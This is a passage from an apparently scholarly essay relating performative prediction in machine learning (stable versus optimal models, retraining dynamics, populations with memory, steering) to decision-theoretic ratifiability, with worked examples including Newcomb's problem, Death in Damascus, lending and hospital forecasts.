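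Mandal's counterexample for global stability is a chain of stages that the agent must survive to get any reward. Take ten stages with two actions at each. One action is safe at every stage, and the other has a 50% chance of ending the episode each time it is taken. The safe action is whichever one the deployed policy favours less. Suppose the learner picks with equal probability between two policies that are both close to a coin toss, one slightly favouring the first action and the other slightly favouring the second. It survives about 5.6% of episodes. A small shift towards the first action helps in half the episodes and hurts as much in the other half, so the mixture is locally stable up to a small error. But a policy that always took the first action would survive every episode in which that action was safe, which is about half of all episodes. Mandal proves that in this kind of chain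 every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

The gap appears only with two or more stages, because a small shift gains nothing unless the agent keeps to the same action throughout. Value-learning agents like those Bell and colleagues study judge each action by assuming that their current policy will choose all later actions. This is harmless in a fixed environment, where a policy is optimal if no change to its action in a single state would improve it. But it can mislead an agent whose environment varies between episodes.

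Mandal recovers approximate global stability if the transition probabilities always stay close to a fixed reference, even if they change abruptly within that range. The remaining error grows with the width of the range. He also shows that a learner that has a limited number of trial runs and observes only the rewards along its own path can't remove the error entirely.

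## What the cases share and where the correspondence breaks

The same test identifies the stable choice in the coin toss, the bank run, Death in Damascus and Newcomb's problem, but that choice can be the best or the worst one available. The table uses the coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the uneven payoffs for Death in Damascus, and a Newcomb predictor who is right 90% of the time.

| Case | Stable | Optimal | Gap | Full retraining | Gradual retraining, small steps |
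|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (θ) | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.028 | Converges to 0.222 | Converges to 0.222 |
| Bank run (forecast) | 10%, 60%, 90% | 100% | 90, 40 or 10 points | Reaches 10% from below 60%, 90% from above | Same as full retraining |
| Death in Damascus (chance of Aleppo) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | Alternates between 0 and 1 | Converges to 2/3 |
| Newcomb's problem (chance of one box) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Reaches 0 in one round | Reaches 0 after many rounds |

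### Steering, feedback and smoothness

Whether a stable choice is also optimal depends on the steering term. At a stable point inside the range of possible models, the learning term is zero, so the performative risk has zero slope only if the steering term is also zero. The steering term is zero in Death in Damascus. It is −0.044 per unit of θ for the coin, so a slightly bolder model does slightly better, and −0.51 for the bank run at 90%. In Newcomb's problem the stable choice is at the edge of the range, where the learning term is +1 and the steering term is −800, in thousands of dollars, so the steering term far outweighs the learning term.

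As with the bank's forecasts, full retraining reaches a stable point from nearby if the slope of the best reply there is between −1 and 1. The slope is 0.1 for the coin and 0 for Newcomb's problem. With the squared loss, gradual retraining moves the forecast some fraction s of the way to the best reply, which multiplies the distance from the stable point by

1 − s(1 − slope).

At the bank's 60% forecast the slope is 1.225, so the factor is above 1 for every s, and both full and gradual retraining move away from the forecast. If the slope were −3, full retraining would overshoot, tripling the error each round, but gradual retraining would converge for any s below 1/2. Strongly self-reinforcing feedback therefore prevents both methods from converging, but under strongly self-defeating feedback gradual retraining can still converge if its steps are small enough. Death in Damascus is the extreme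 self-defeating case, because the best reply jumps from 1 to 0 at the stable mixture.

If the data change abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no stable forecast to converge to, as in the example from Perdomo and colleagues where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 1/2. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo consider a firm in this example that retrains on all its data so far instead of only the latest. Starting from 1/2, its forecasts are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching the optimal forecast of 1/2. None of these forecasts is stable, but choosing at random from a long run of them is nearly stable, because about half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on them.

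Their general theorem is that if a learner has regret R after T rounds, measured on the data its own models produced, then a model drawn at random from its first T models is stable up to an error of R/T, whatever the distribution map. Randomizing also avoids the need to find a single stable model, which can be PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1. This means it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

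Retraining on all past data doesn't help the traveller in Damascus, because the guarantee for that method needs a curved loss and his is linear. Starting from a = 0.5, he settles into a cycle of two days in Aleppo and one in Damascus. These are the right proportions, but he is certain where he will go each day, and Death foresees it. He averages 3.33, while always going to Aleppo would average 6.67 if Death kept the same pattern of visits. Gradual retraining with shrinking steps does have a guarantee for a linear loss.

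### Deploying a model causes its data

The distribution map is causal, unlike the link between act and prediction in Newcomb's problem, so a causalist choosing which model to deploy would want the optimal one. The causal link also affects which models are ratifiable. Skyrms's definition of ratifiability requires states that the agent can't influence. A lender influences how many borrowers default, but it can't influence how borrowers would respond to each kind of loan. In the two-model example, the relevant state is therefore "10% default on cheap loans and 30% on expensive ones", which is true whatever the lender decides. If we put that state into Skyrms's formula, the mild model has a loss of 0.09 and the harsh model 0.21, whichever model the lender decides on. Only the mild model is then ratifiable, although both are stable. When the states are ones the agent can't influence, the ratifiable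 models are always the optimal ones.

The main application in the founding paper, strategic classification, has the same causal order. A bank publishes its rule for judging loan applicants, and the applicants then adjust whatever they can, such as their number of credit lines, to get a better result. Perdomo and colleagues show that the bank's best strategy as the leader in this game is the performatively optimal model.

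The best reply is that some choosers are right to take the data as given. Suppose that many websites forecast whether the concert will sell out, and that the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5 times their average forecast. Each site picks the forecast with the lowest expected squared loss, taking the other sites' forecasts as given and counting its own effect on buyers. With n sites of equal weight, they settle on

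(0.6 − 0.5/n)/(1 − 1/n).

| Number of websites | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (the formula doesn't apply) |
| 2 | 70% |
| 10 | 61.1% |
| 100 | 60.1% |

The stable forecast is 60%, so a hundred causalists who each understand their own influence come within about a tenth of a percentage point of it. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to such settings, where each firm's data depend on every firm's model. This happens, for example, when several navigation apps route drivers over the same roads.

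That justification doesn't apply to a firm that dominates its market. For such a firm, the correspondence describes only the training step, which compares models on records that can no longer change. A causalist would also divide the cases differently than the table suggests, deploying the optimal model in the coin's row and, if the game is played once, making the stable choice in Newcomb's row.

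### Believed and actual data

Jeffrey's test uses the probabilities a person expects to have after deciding, which may be wrong, whereas stability depends on the data that actually result. Suppose a firm running the coin model thinks ε is 0.3 when it is really 0.1. The model θ = 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 is ratifiable by the firm's own beliefs, but the stable model is θ = 0.222. If the firm deploys θ = 0.286, it expects heads 78.6% of the time when X = +1 but gets heads only 72.9%.

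Performative stability and ratifiability both depend only on how a choice compares with its alternatives under the conditions that go with that choice, so they agree for anyone whose beliefs about those conditions are accurate. A firm that runs the stable model and has looked at the resulting data can be wrong about how people would react to every other model, and its choice is still ratifiable given its beliefs. Someone who faces Newcomb's problem once can't check their beliefs this way before choosing.

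Oesterheld and colleagues allow two readings of their function f, which gives the probabilities that follow a forecast. It can be the expert's own belief, in which case adjusting the forecast is part of the expert's thinking, or the true distribution, in which case the adjustment is machine learning. They add that the two are not strictly separate, since an agent could run either procedure internally and a developer could use either for training. They also warn that a trained system may pursue a different objective when it makes new predictions. Even if training settles on a true forecast, then, the resulting system needn't reason like a deliberator looking for one.

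### Deliberating in thought and retraining by deployment

Unlike Skyrms's deliberator, a firm that retrains bears real losses on the way to a stable model, but these can be small. In Death in Damascus, a mixture that differs from the stable mixture of 2/3 by x earns 15x² less per day. Gradual retraining from a = 0.5 with a step size of 0.02 cuts the distance to 2/3 by 30% each round, so the losses total 0.82, about an eighth of one day's payoff at the stable mixture. Full retraining from the same start loses an average of 4.17 a day indefinitely.

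Firms can also update a model without deploying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these private updates, as opposed to public ones, a distinction they borrow from Grunberg and Modigliani's work on forecasts. Private updates resemble deliberation but lack the feedback it depends on. A deliberator revises the expected data after every step, whereas a firm making private updates keeps using data from the last model it deployed.

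Suppose the traveller takes ten steps of gradual retraining between trips, again with a step size of 0.02. Starting from a = 0.5, each step adds 0.05, because the data don't change between trips, and after ten steps he is certain to go to Aleppo. Ten more steps on the next day's data make him certain to stay in Damascus. His gradual retraining has become full retraining, and he resembles Skyrms's cautious deliberator less as he takes more steps between trips.

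Private updates reduce the number of deployments a firm needs. If it collects a number of examples proportional to k² before its kth deployment, the number of deployments needed to reach a squared error of δ grows as 1/√δ, and the total number of examples grows as 1/δ^1.5. If it deploys after every update, both grow as 1/δ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that deploying after every update works especially well when the data depend weakly on the deployed model, and that updating privately before deploying converges faster when the dependence is stronger. The guarantees for both methods require ε < γ/β, which excludes the traveller's linear loss.

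The deliberator also has no sampling error. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for full retraining on finite samples requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the usual threshold, and the number of examples it requires per round grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten variables, halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample by about a thousand. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures avoid this exponential growth.

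To deliberate as Skyrms describes, a firm would have to estimate the distribution map and then simulate the reactions to each step. But once it had the map, it could calculate the optimal model directly. The deliberator in Newcomb's problem also knows the map but has a reason not to use it that way, because they believe the act can't change what is in the box, and a firm whose model changes its data doesn't have that reason.

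### Populations that remember

So far, D(θ) has depended only on the model now in use. People often take time to react, though, and what they do now depends on what earlier models led them to do. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the previous distribution d and the new model θ and returns the next distribution:

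d′ = Tr(d; θ).

In one of their examples, a fraction δ of the data responds to the new model each round and the rest stays as it was. Suppose δ is 1/4 and the two-model lender has long used the harsh model, so that 30% of borrowers default. It now switches to the mild model, under which 10% would eventually default. The default rate falls to 25% in the first round, 21.3% in the second and 18.4% in the third. The mild model fits better only once the rate is below 20%, so a lender that retrains after one or two rounds returns to the harsh model. The mild model is stable and optimal in the long run, but it fails the stability test in the first two rounds after deployment.

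Memory also makes convergence harder. Brown and colleagues give an example with the squared loss in which the outcome each round is 1 + ε × (the last outcome) + ε × (the current forecast). Full retraining forecasts the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the one before, and the process settles only if ε is below 1/2. Without memory, the threshold for this loss would be 1. With ε = 0.6 and a first outcome of 1, the outcomes are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing without limit.

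Repeated small reactions add up. If the firm kept the same forecast θ, the outcome would settle at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so a reaction of 0.6 in one round becomes 1.5 in the long run. In general, a sensitivity of ε per round becomes at most ε/(1 − ε), which reaches 1 when ε is 1/2. Brown and colleagues prove that full retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Their bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)), so memory loosens the original bound by a factor of 1/(1 − ε).

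One can repair the correspondence by letting D(θ) stand for the distribution the population settles into if θ stays in use. Brown and colleagues call a model and a distribution a stable pair if the distribution doesn't change while the model is in use and the model is the best one for that distribution. The model in such a pair is performatively stable under this long-run map. In decision-theoretic terms, the states are the conditions to expect after sticking to a decision for a long time.

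Testing for stability then takes time. Brown and colleagues analyse a delayed form of retraining, in which the firm waits until the data have nearly settled before it trains a new model. They simulated it with credit data on 18,357 people, copied into three groups that reacted respectively to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Retraining every third round always took more rounds overall than retraining every round, but it needed fewer retrainings when people reacted weakly or moderately. In the first ten rounds, at the moderate setting, the group that reacted fastest got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest group under ordinary retraining, and 2.09% more under delayed retraining. Brown and colleagues saw no clear advantage for either method in how it treated the groups.

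The repair fails if the population doesn't settle, or if where it settles depends on where it started. Brown and colleagues exclude both by assuming that ε is below 1. Without that assumption, the data may alternate between two distributions while the model stays the same. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies populations of several groups whose shares change with the model's accuracy for each group. Suppose people leave a service that predicts poorly for them, and nobody joins a group once it is empty. The firm's remaining data then come from the groups its model already served well, and switching to a model that would suit the others doesn't bring them back. The same model can therefore have different long-run data depending on who was there when it went into use, so no single D(θ) exists.

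Memory can also give a causalist a reason to take one box. Suppose a player meets the Newcomb predictor every day, and the chance of the million is a running average of past choices in which the latest has a weight of 10%. Taking one box today costs $1,000 and raises the chance of the million by 10 percentage points tomorrow, 9 the day after, and so on. If the player values each day's money at 90% of the previous day's, these higher chances are worth about $474,000 today. Today's choice, which was only evidence about the million in Nozick's story, now affects the chance of getting it in later rounds. Full retraining does not account for that effect, so it still leads to taking both boxes.

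*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a population with memory as a Markov decision process. The state is the current distribution, the action is the model to deploy, and the performative risk serves as the reward. Brown and colleagues define an optimal model by comparing only firms that keep one model in use forever. Such a process also allows a firm to vary its model as the population changes, for instance by accepting a poor fit for a few rounds to shift the data to a better distribution. The lender would have to do this to leave the harsh model.

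## Whether to want a stable model or a ratifiable act

Full retraining would never make the lender leave the harsh model. Whether a firm should be satisfied with that depends on what makes a stable model worth having. Philosophers face a corresponding question about ratifiable acts.

### Advice that undoes itself

Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, imagines a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire. The traveller knows that the library burned and that nobody can change the past. If she stops either general, the other must have had the orders, so she should have stopped him instead. According to causal decision theory, she should stop the general on the left while she expects to stop the one on the right, but once she settles on the left, she should stop the one on the right.

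Gallow thinks a permission that lapses whenever someone uses it is not a real permission. If an act is rational, a person should be rational in choosing it when they choose it. Ratifiable acts meet this requirement.

Gallow's Three Doors case illustrates this demand. Door P pays $100 and door X costs $100, both for certain. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor expected you to choose X, and nothing otherwise. If you are 99.5% sure that you will choose X, Q has an expected value of $100.50, so causal decision theory recommends Q over P. But nobody has a reason to choose X, and anyone who chooses Q gets nothing. P is the only ratifiable choice. Gallow says that verdicts like causal decision theory's in this case lead many philosophers to look for a replacement, though he doesn't offer the case as a refutation of the theory.

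### No ratifiable act, or too many

In 2007 Andy Egan described a man called Paul who can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. Paul would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. He would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him, death −100 and the present world 0. If he starts with a 5% suspicion that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 4.5, and causal decision theory recommends it. Given that he decides to press, however, the chance that he is a psychopath might be 90%, and pressing is then worth −89. Given that he decides to refrain, the chance might be 3%, and pressing would be worth 6.7, so neither act is ratifiable.

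Egan holds that Paul should refrain, and most readers agree. The ratifiability test can't support that verdict because it rejects both acts, even though refraining forgoes a benefit of 6.7 while pressing probably kills him. Deliberation doesn't settle the matter either, because with these numbers it stops when Paul is about 7% likely to press, and at that point both acts are worth 0. Measuring how far each act falls short of its best alternative would distinguish them, and David James Barnett defended a graded notion of ratifiability in 2022.

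Neal discusses a case from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) in which a causalist loses money because no act is ratifiable. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 into each box that he expects the buyer not to take. Whatever the buyer decides, another option then looks better. The seller can't expect the buyer to take both boxes, so at least one box has at least an even chance of holding $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50. A causalist therefore always buys. If the seller never errs, the causalist pays $1 for an empty box, while someone who declines loses nothing. Tossing a coin to choose between the boxes would win 50 cents on average, so the case has to rule that out.

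The ratifiability test rules out too little when several acts are ratifiable. Gallow considers someone who must choose which of two embryos to fertilise and who thinks that only the interests of actual people count. Whichever embryo she picks will become an actual person with a life worth living, and the other's interests won't count. Both choices are therefore ratifiable, even if one of the two people would have a far better life. The lender's harsh model is stable for a similar reason.

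One-boxers object that ratifiability picks the wrong act even when only one act is ratifiable, since people who take both of Newcomb's boxes leave with less money. Neal answers with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for all participants. Evidential decision theory still recommends taking one box to a participant who considers herself typical, because her doing so would be good news about the prediction. But the opaque box has the same contents for everyone, so those who take both boxes leave $1,000 richer than those who take one.

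This answer doesn't work for the standard problem, where one-boxers do leave richer on average. There, Neal can only reply that no participant's choice changes what is in the box, and he admits that the complaint is "at least somewhat troubling".

### Gallow's theorem

One could also stop testing acts one at a time and look for a theory whose advice never depends on what a person expects to do. Gallow calls such a theory stable, which is different from a model being performatively stable. A stable theory ranks acts using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. Evidential decision theory is stable, and so is the rule that an act is rational if some deliberational equilibrium gives it a positive probability.

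Gallow proves that any plausible stable theory violates the Sure Thing Principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage put forward in 1954. To see its appeal, suppose someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, no money will change hands, so you can ignore that possibility and ask only whether the bet is good if the world survives. Gallow's causal version reads:

Suppose your choice has no effect on whether E is true, and A and B are equally rational given that E is false. Then A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B given that E is true.

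The proof also assumes that an act is irrational if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative, and that a risk-neutral person should treat an expected amount like a known one. A stable theory can then use only the expected value of each act given each possible decision. These values form the grid of decoupled risks with the signs reversed.

Suppose we add a state in which every act has the same payoff, such as a cancelled game with a fixed refund, and this state is possible only given a decision for A. The choice doesn't affect whether the state obtains, and every act does equally well in it, so by the principle adding it can't change which acts are rational. But it changes every number in row A of this grid and none in the other rows. So we can add a constant to a single row, or multiply the row by a positive number, without changing which acts are rational.

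Now suppose that a perfect predictor puts a prize worth 1 in whichever of two boxes, A and B, you won't choose. But whichever you choose, there is a 20% chance that the prediction is ignored and the prize goes in A.

| Decision | A, predictor only | B, predictor only | A, with the 20% chance | B, with the 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| For B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With only the predictor, the grid is symmetrical, so a stable theory must treat A and B as equally rational. With the 20% chance added, A is better in that event and equal otherwise, so by the principle A is better overall. But subtracting 0.2 from the altered row and then dividing by 0.6 restores the original grid. So the theory would have to hold both that A is better than B in the original problem and that they are equal.

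Gallow derives a similar contradiction from a weaker principle, which lets one ignore a state only if two acts have exactly the same outcome in it. A prize is in one of three boxes. Someone who chooses A thinks it is in A with probability 2/6, in B with probability 3/6 and in C with probability 1/6. The pattern rotates for the other choices, so someone who chooses B assigns probability 2/6 to B, 3/6 to C and 1/6 to A. By symmetry, the three choices are equally rational. If the prize is in C, choosing A and choosing B both win nothing, so the principle lets one ignore that state. The prize is then in B with probability 3/5 for someone who chooses A and 2/3 for someone who chooses B. Choosing C can no longer win, and once one drops that option, B is better than A, which contradicts their being equally rational.

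Gallow concludes that philosophers must either accept unstable advice or give up the principle. The changes to the grid don't affect Jeffrey's test, because they never alter which entry in a row is best. The test avoids the contradiction only because it doesn't rank the acts it rejects, and it rejects both acts in the two-box problem.

### Newcomb insurance

Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, devised a game in 2014 that troubles causalists in another way. Neal's August 2026 paper examines it at length. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the player must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

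| Strategy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the predictor did, each strategy with a "right" bet pays $50 less than one of the strategies with a "wrong" bet, so a causalist who plans ahead will bet "wrong". But if the predictor is right 80% of the time, neither strategy with a "wrong" bet is ratifiable. If the causalist has decided to take one box, taking both would be worth $135 instead of $75. If they have decided to take both, that is worth only $15. And when the time comes to bet, the boxes are already chosen, so a "right" bet gains $5 on average and a "wrong" bet loses $5. The causalist will then bet "right" and end up with a strategy they ruled out when planning. Ahmed designed the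 case to weaken the charge that one-boxers could have done better whatever the prediction was, since the same is true of causalists here.

Neal replies that no ordinary predictor could run this game. A causalist who keeps switching between the two "wrong" strategies ends up choosing more or less at random. The switching balances out when the player gives each prediction a probability of 1/2. If the final choice is random, and so independent of the prediction, an ordinary predictor is right half the time, not 80% of the time.

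A predictor that simulated the player's thoughts in detail might do better, but then the player could be the simulation. That possibility would make taking one box and betting "right" the only ratifiable strategy. It earns close to $125, and evidential decision theory also recommends it. Neal doubts, though, that anyone could accurately simulate a person who keeps wavering.

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells (2019) take such instability as a reason to restrict which quantities a decision rule may require people to maximize. In the definition Neal quotes, a person has "stable access" to a quantity if there is an option that she can know maximizes it, and she could still know this given that she chooses it. The insurance player lacks stable access to causal expected utility when comparing whole strategies. In Newcomb's problem the chooser has it, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever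 she believes about the prediction.

Stable access requires more than ratifiability because the option must look best both before and after the decision. In Three Doors, P is ratifiable, but someone nearly sure of choosing X does not see P as best beforehand. A firm that judges models by their loss on current data has stable access to that measure only if the best model for those data is also performatively stable. A firm that knows its distribution map avoids this problem if it judges models by performative risk, which doesn't depend on the model now in use.

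### What a stable model offers

A firm with a stable model can stop retraining, because no other model would do better on the data that arrive while the stable model is in use. If the model forecasts probabilities, its forecasts are generally true once announced, like those of the coin's stable model.

Another advantage is that retraining gives a model credit for learning about people but not for steering them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that steering on a platform means pushing people towards whatever suits the platform's objective. Retraining never favours a model on the grounds that it would make people more predictable.

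How much this matters depends on the firm's performative power, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define as the largest average change the firm could cause in people's data through any action open to it. Under suitable conditions, the gain from replacing the best model for current data with the performatively optimal one is at most a constant times this power, so a firm with little power has little to gain from steering people. They compare a firm without power to a "price taker" in economics, which must accept market conditions as they are. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions add to it, and two firms with interchangeable services have none.

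Stability removes the reward for steering outcomes, but the model still influences them. The lender's harsh model keeps default rates at 30%, although nothing in its training favours high default rates. A stable model may also not exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in the standard model of applicants who adjust their features to get a favourable classification, stable points no longer exist if even a small share of applicants don't respond strategically.

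### Aiming for the optimum

Miller and colleagues argue that a firm should minimize performative risk directly, since a stable model can be the worst one available. But the model that minimizes this risk may give a biased forecast. In one of their examples, the outcome always averages μ, but its standard deviation is ε times the forecast. The stable forecast is μ, and the optimal one is μ/(1 + ε²). With μ = 100 and ε = 0.5, the optimal forecast is 80. It lowers the average squared error from 2,500 to 2,000 by making the outcomes less variable, but it understates their average by 20.

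In another example, the average outcome equals the model's prediction, and outcomes vary more when the prediction is higher. Every model is then stable, so stability doesn't help us choose between them. The optimal model predicts zero for everyone, which makes every outcome exactly zero. Miller and colleagues mention students who stop studying because a model predicts they will fail an exam. If exam scores behaved as in this example, the most accurate model would reduce every score to zero.

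They tested their two-stage method, which first estimates the distribution map, on a simulator of loan applicants who adjust their features. Even when the applicants reacted very weakly, the method was clearly more accurate than two forms of gradual retraining. It needed a few thousand samples, whereas a method that estimated gradients by trial and error hadn't fully converged after a million. When the applicants reacted 1 million times more strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and retraining stopped improving much after about 10,000 samples.

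Later work, including Hardt's two-round method, reduced the need for trial deployments. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) use the data from one deployed model to rule out others. A rival's loss on that data can differ from its performative risk by at most L_zε times the distance between the rival and the deployed model. In the coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable model has a loss of 0.2006, and a model that calls every toss with certainty has a loss of 0.278 on the same data. Deploying the second model could lower its loss by at most 0.056, to 0.222, so the firm can discard it without trying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2024 result by Lin and Zrnic that even a somewhat wrong model of people's reactions can beat assumption-free search when data are scarce.

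The better the method for finding the optimum, the more the choice of objective matters. Jagadeesan and colleagues found in 2021 that a firm's optimal rule burdens applicants more if the firm assumes they are perfectly rational than if it makes any of a broad class of other assumptions. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that depends only on the data, such as one on the average default rate, so that the firm looks for a model that is both accurate and good for borrowers.

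Such a penalty has no effect on retraining. It adds the same amount to every entry in a row of the grid of decoupled risks, so the best entry in the row stays the same. Gallow's proof treats this kind of change as irrelevant to rational choice. That seems reasonable when the chooser can't affect the states, but a lender does affect how many people default, and ignoring the penalty means ignoring harm that the lender causes.

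### Influence as a means

Both debates are about whether choosers may count their connection with the conditions as a way of getting a better result. A one-boxer counts it, and a causalist objects that the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. Neal illustrates the objection with a voter who is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. The voter supports the liberal candidate, but takes her own decision to vote as a sign that other conscientious people, most of them conservative, will vote too. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore stay at home, even though her vote wouldn't cause any conservatives to vote.

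A firm really does influence its data, so the causalist has no such objection to its steering. The remaining question is whether the people whose behaviour changes would endorse the change. Fybish and Susnjak describe two views that the philosopher Khosrowi distinguishes. On the "appraisal" view, a prediction's influence can be a merit. On the "mitigation" view, modellers should anticipate people's responses and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may lose real benefits.

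A platform might forecast whether a viewer will choose football over music each evening. With varied recommendations, she chooses football 60% of the time. If the platform uses a narrow model that forecasts 95%, it fills her page with football until she does choose it 95% of the time.

| Model in use | Loss of the varied model | Loss of the narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Narrow | 0.17 | 0.05 |

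Both models are stable, and the narrow one is optimal. A platform that minimized performative risk would narrow her tastes because that makes her easier to predict. If she wouldn't want that, a platform that starts with varied recommendations and only retrains serves her better. A penalty of 0.3 on narrowed viewing would make the varied model optimal, but a platform that already uses the narrow model would still keep it if it only retrained. It would also need a method that takes the penalty into account.

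The hospital readmission example supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose that 30% of a group of patients would return to hospital, and that a forecast of 25% or more triggers follow-up care that halves the risk. A forecast of 30% then leads to a rate of 15%, and a forecast of 15% leads to a rate of 30%. No forecast is stable, and full retraining would alternate between these two, leaving every second group without follow-up. The performatively optimal forecast is 25%, which is false but gets the patients their care. The forecast is meant to steer the outcome here, and the patients want it to.

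The squared loss favors follow-up only because a 15% risk is easier to predict than a 30% one. A hospital could avoid relying on this coincidence by forecasting the risk patients would face without follow-up. The flag doesn't change that risk, so 30% would be a correct and stable forecast. To estimate it, the hospital would need data on similar patients who received no follow-up.

Pursuing a low loss in the same way would be disastrous with forecasts of death. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying under treatment, and doctors withdraw treatment if the forecast exceeds 80%, after which death is certain. Forecasts of 60% and 100% are then both accurate once announced, with losses of 0.24 and 0, so the optimal forecast is the one that ends the treatment. The hospital should want the 60% forecast, which is also stable, but retraining will settle on it only if the first forecast is no higher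 than 80%.
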